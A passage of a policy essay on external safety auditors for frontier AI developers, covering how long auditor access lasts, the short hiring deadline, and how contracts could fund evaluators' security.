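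The auditors may also keep their access for a long time. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they will "monitor model safety". If this means continuous monitoring, the auditors will need ongoing access, and a stolen login would stay useful for much longer than one issued for a week of pre-launch tests.

The companies had four weeks from that meeting to hire somebody. The short deadline favours large accounting and security firms, which already have security staff and standard contracts but may know less about testing frontier models. METR does not take money from AI companies, so it presumably could not accept a paid contract. Smaller nonprofits could compete if a developer paid for their security as part of the contract.

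Each developer can still put the missing security duty into its own contract. Small nonprofits will probably drop out if the developer demands strong security without paying for it. A nonprofit that receives a generous fee with no security requirement may spend the money on more researchers. A contract that sets a security standard, covers the evaluator's cost of meeting it and lets the developer check the result would address both the budget and the incentive. It would still not cover harm to people outside the contract, unless the government made their protection a condition of the accord.
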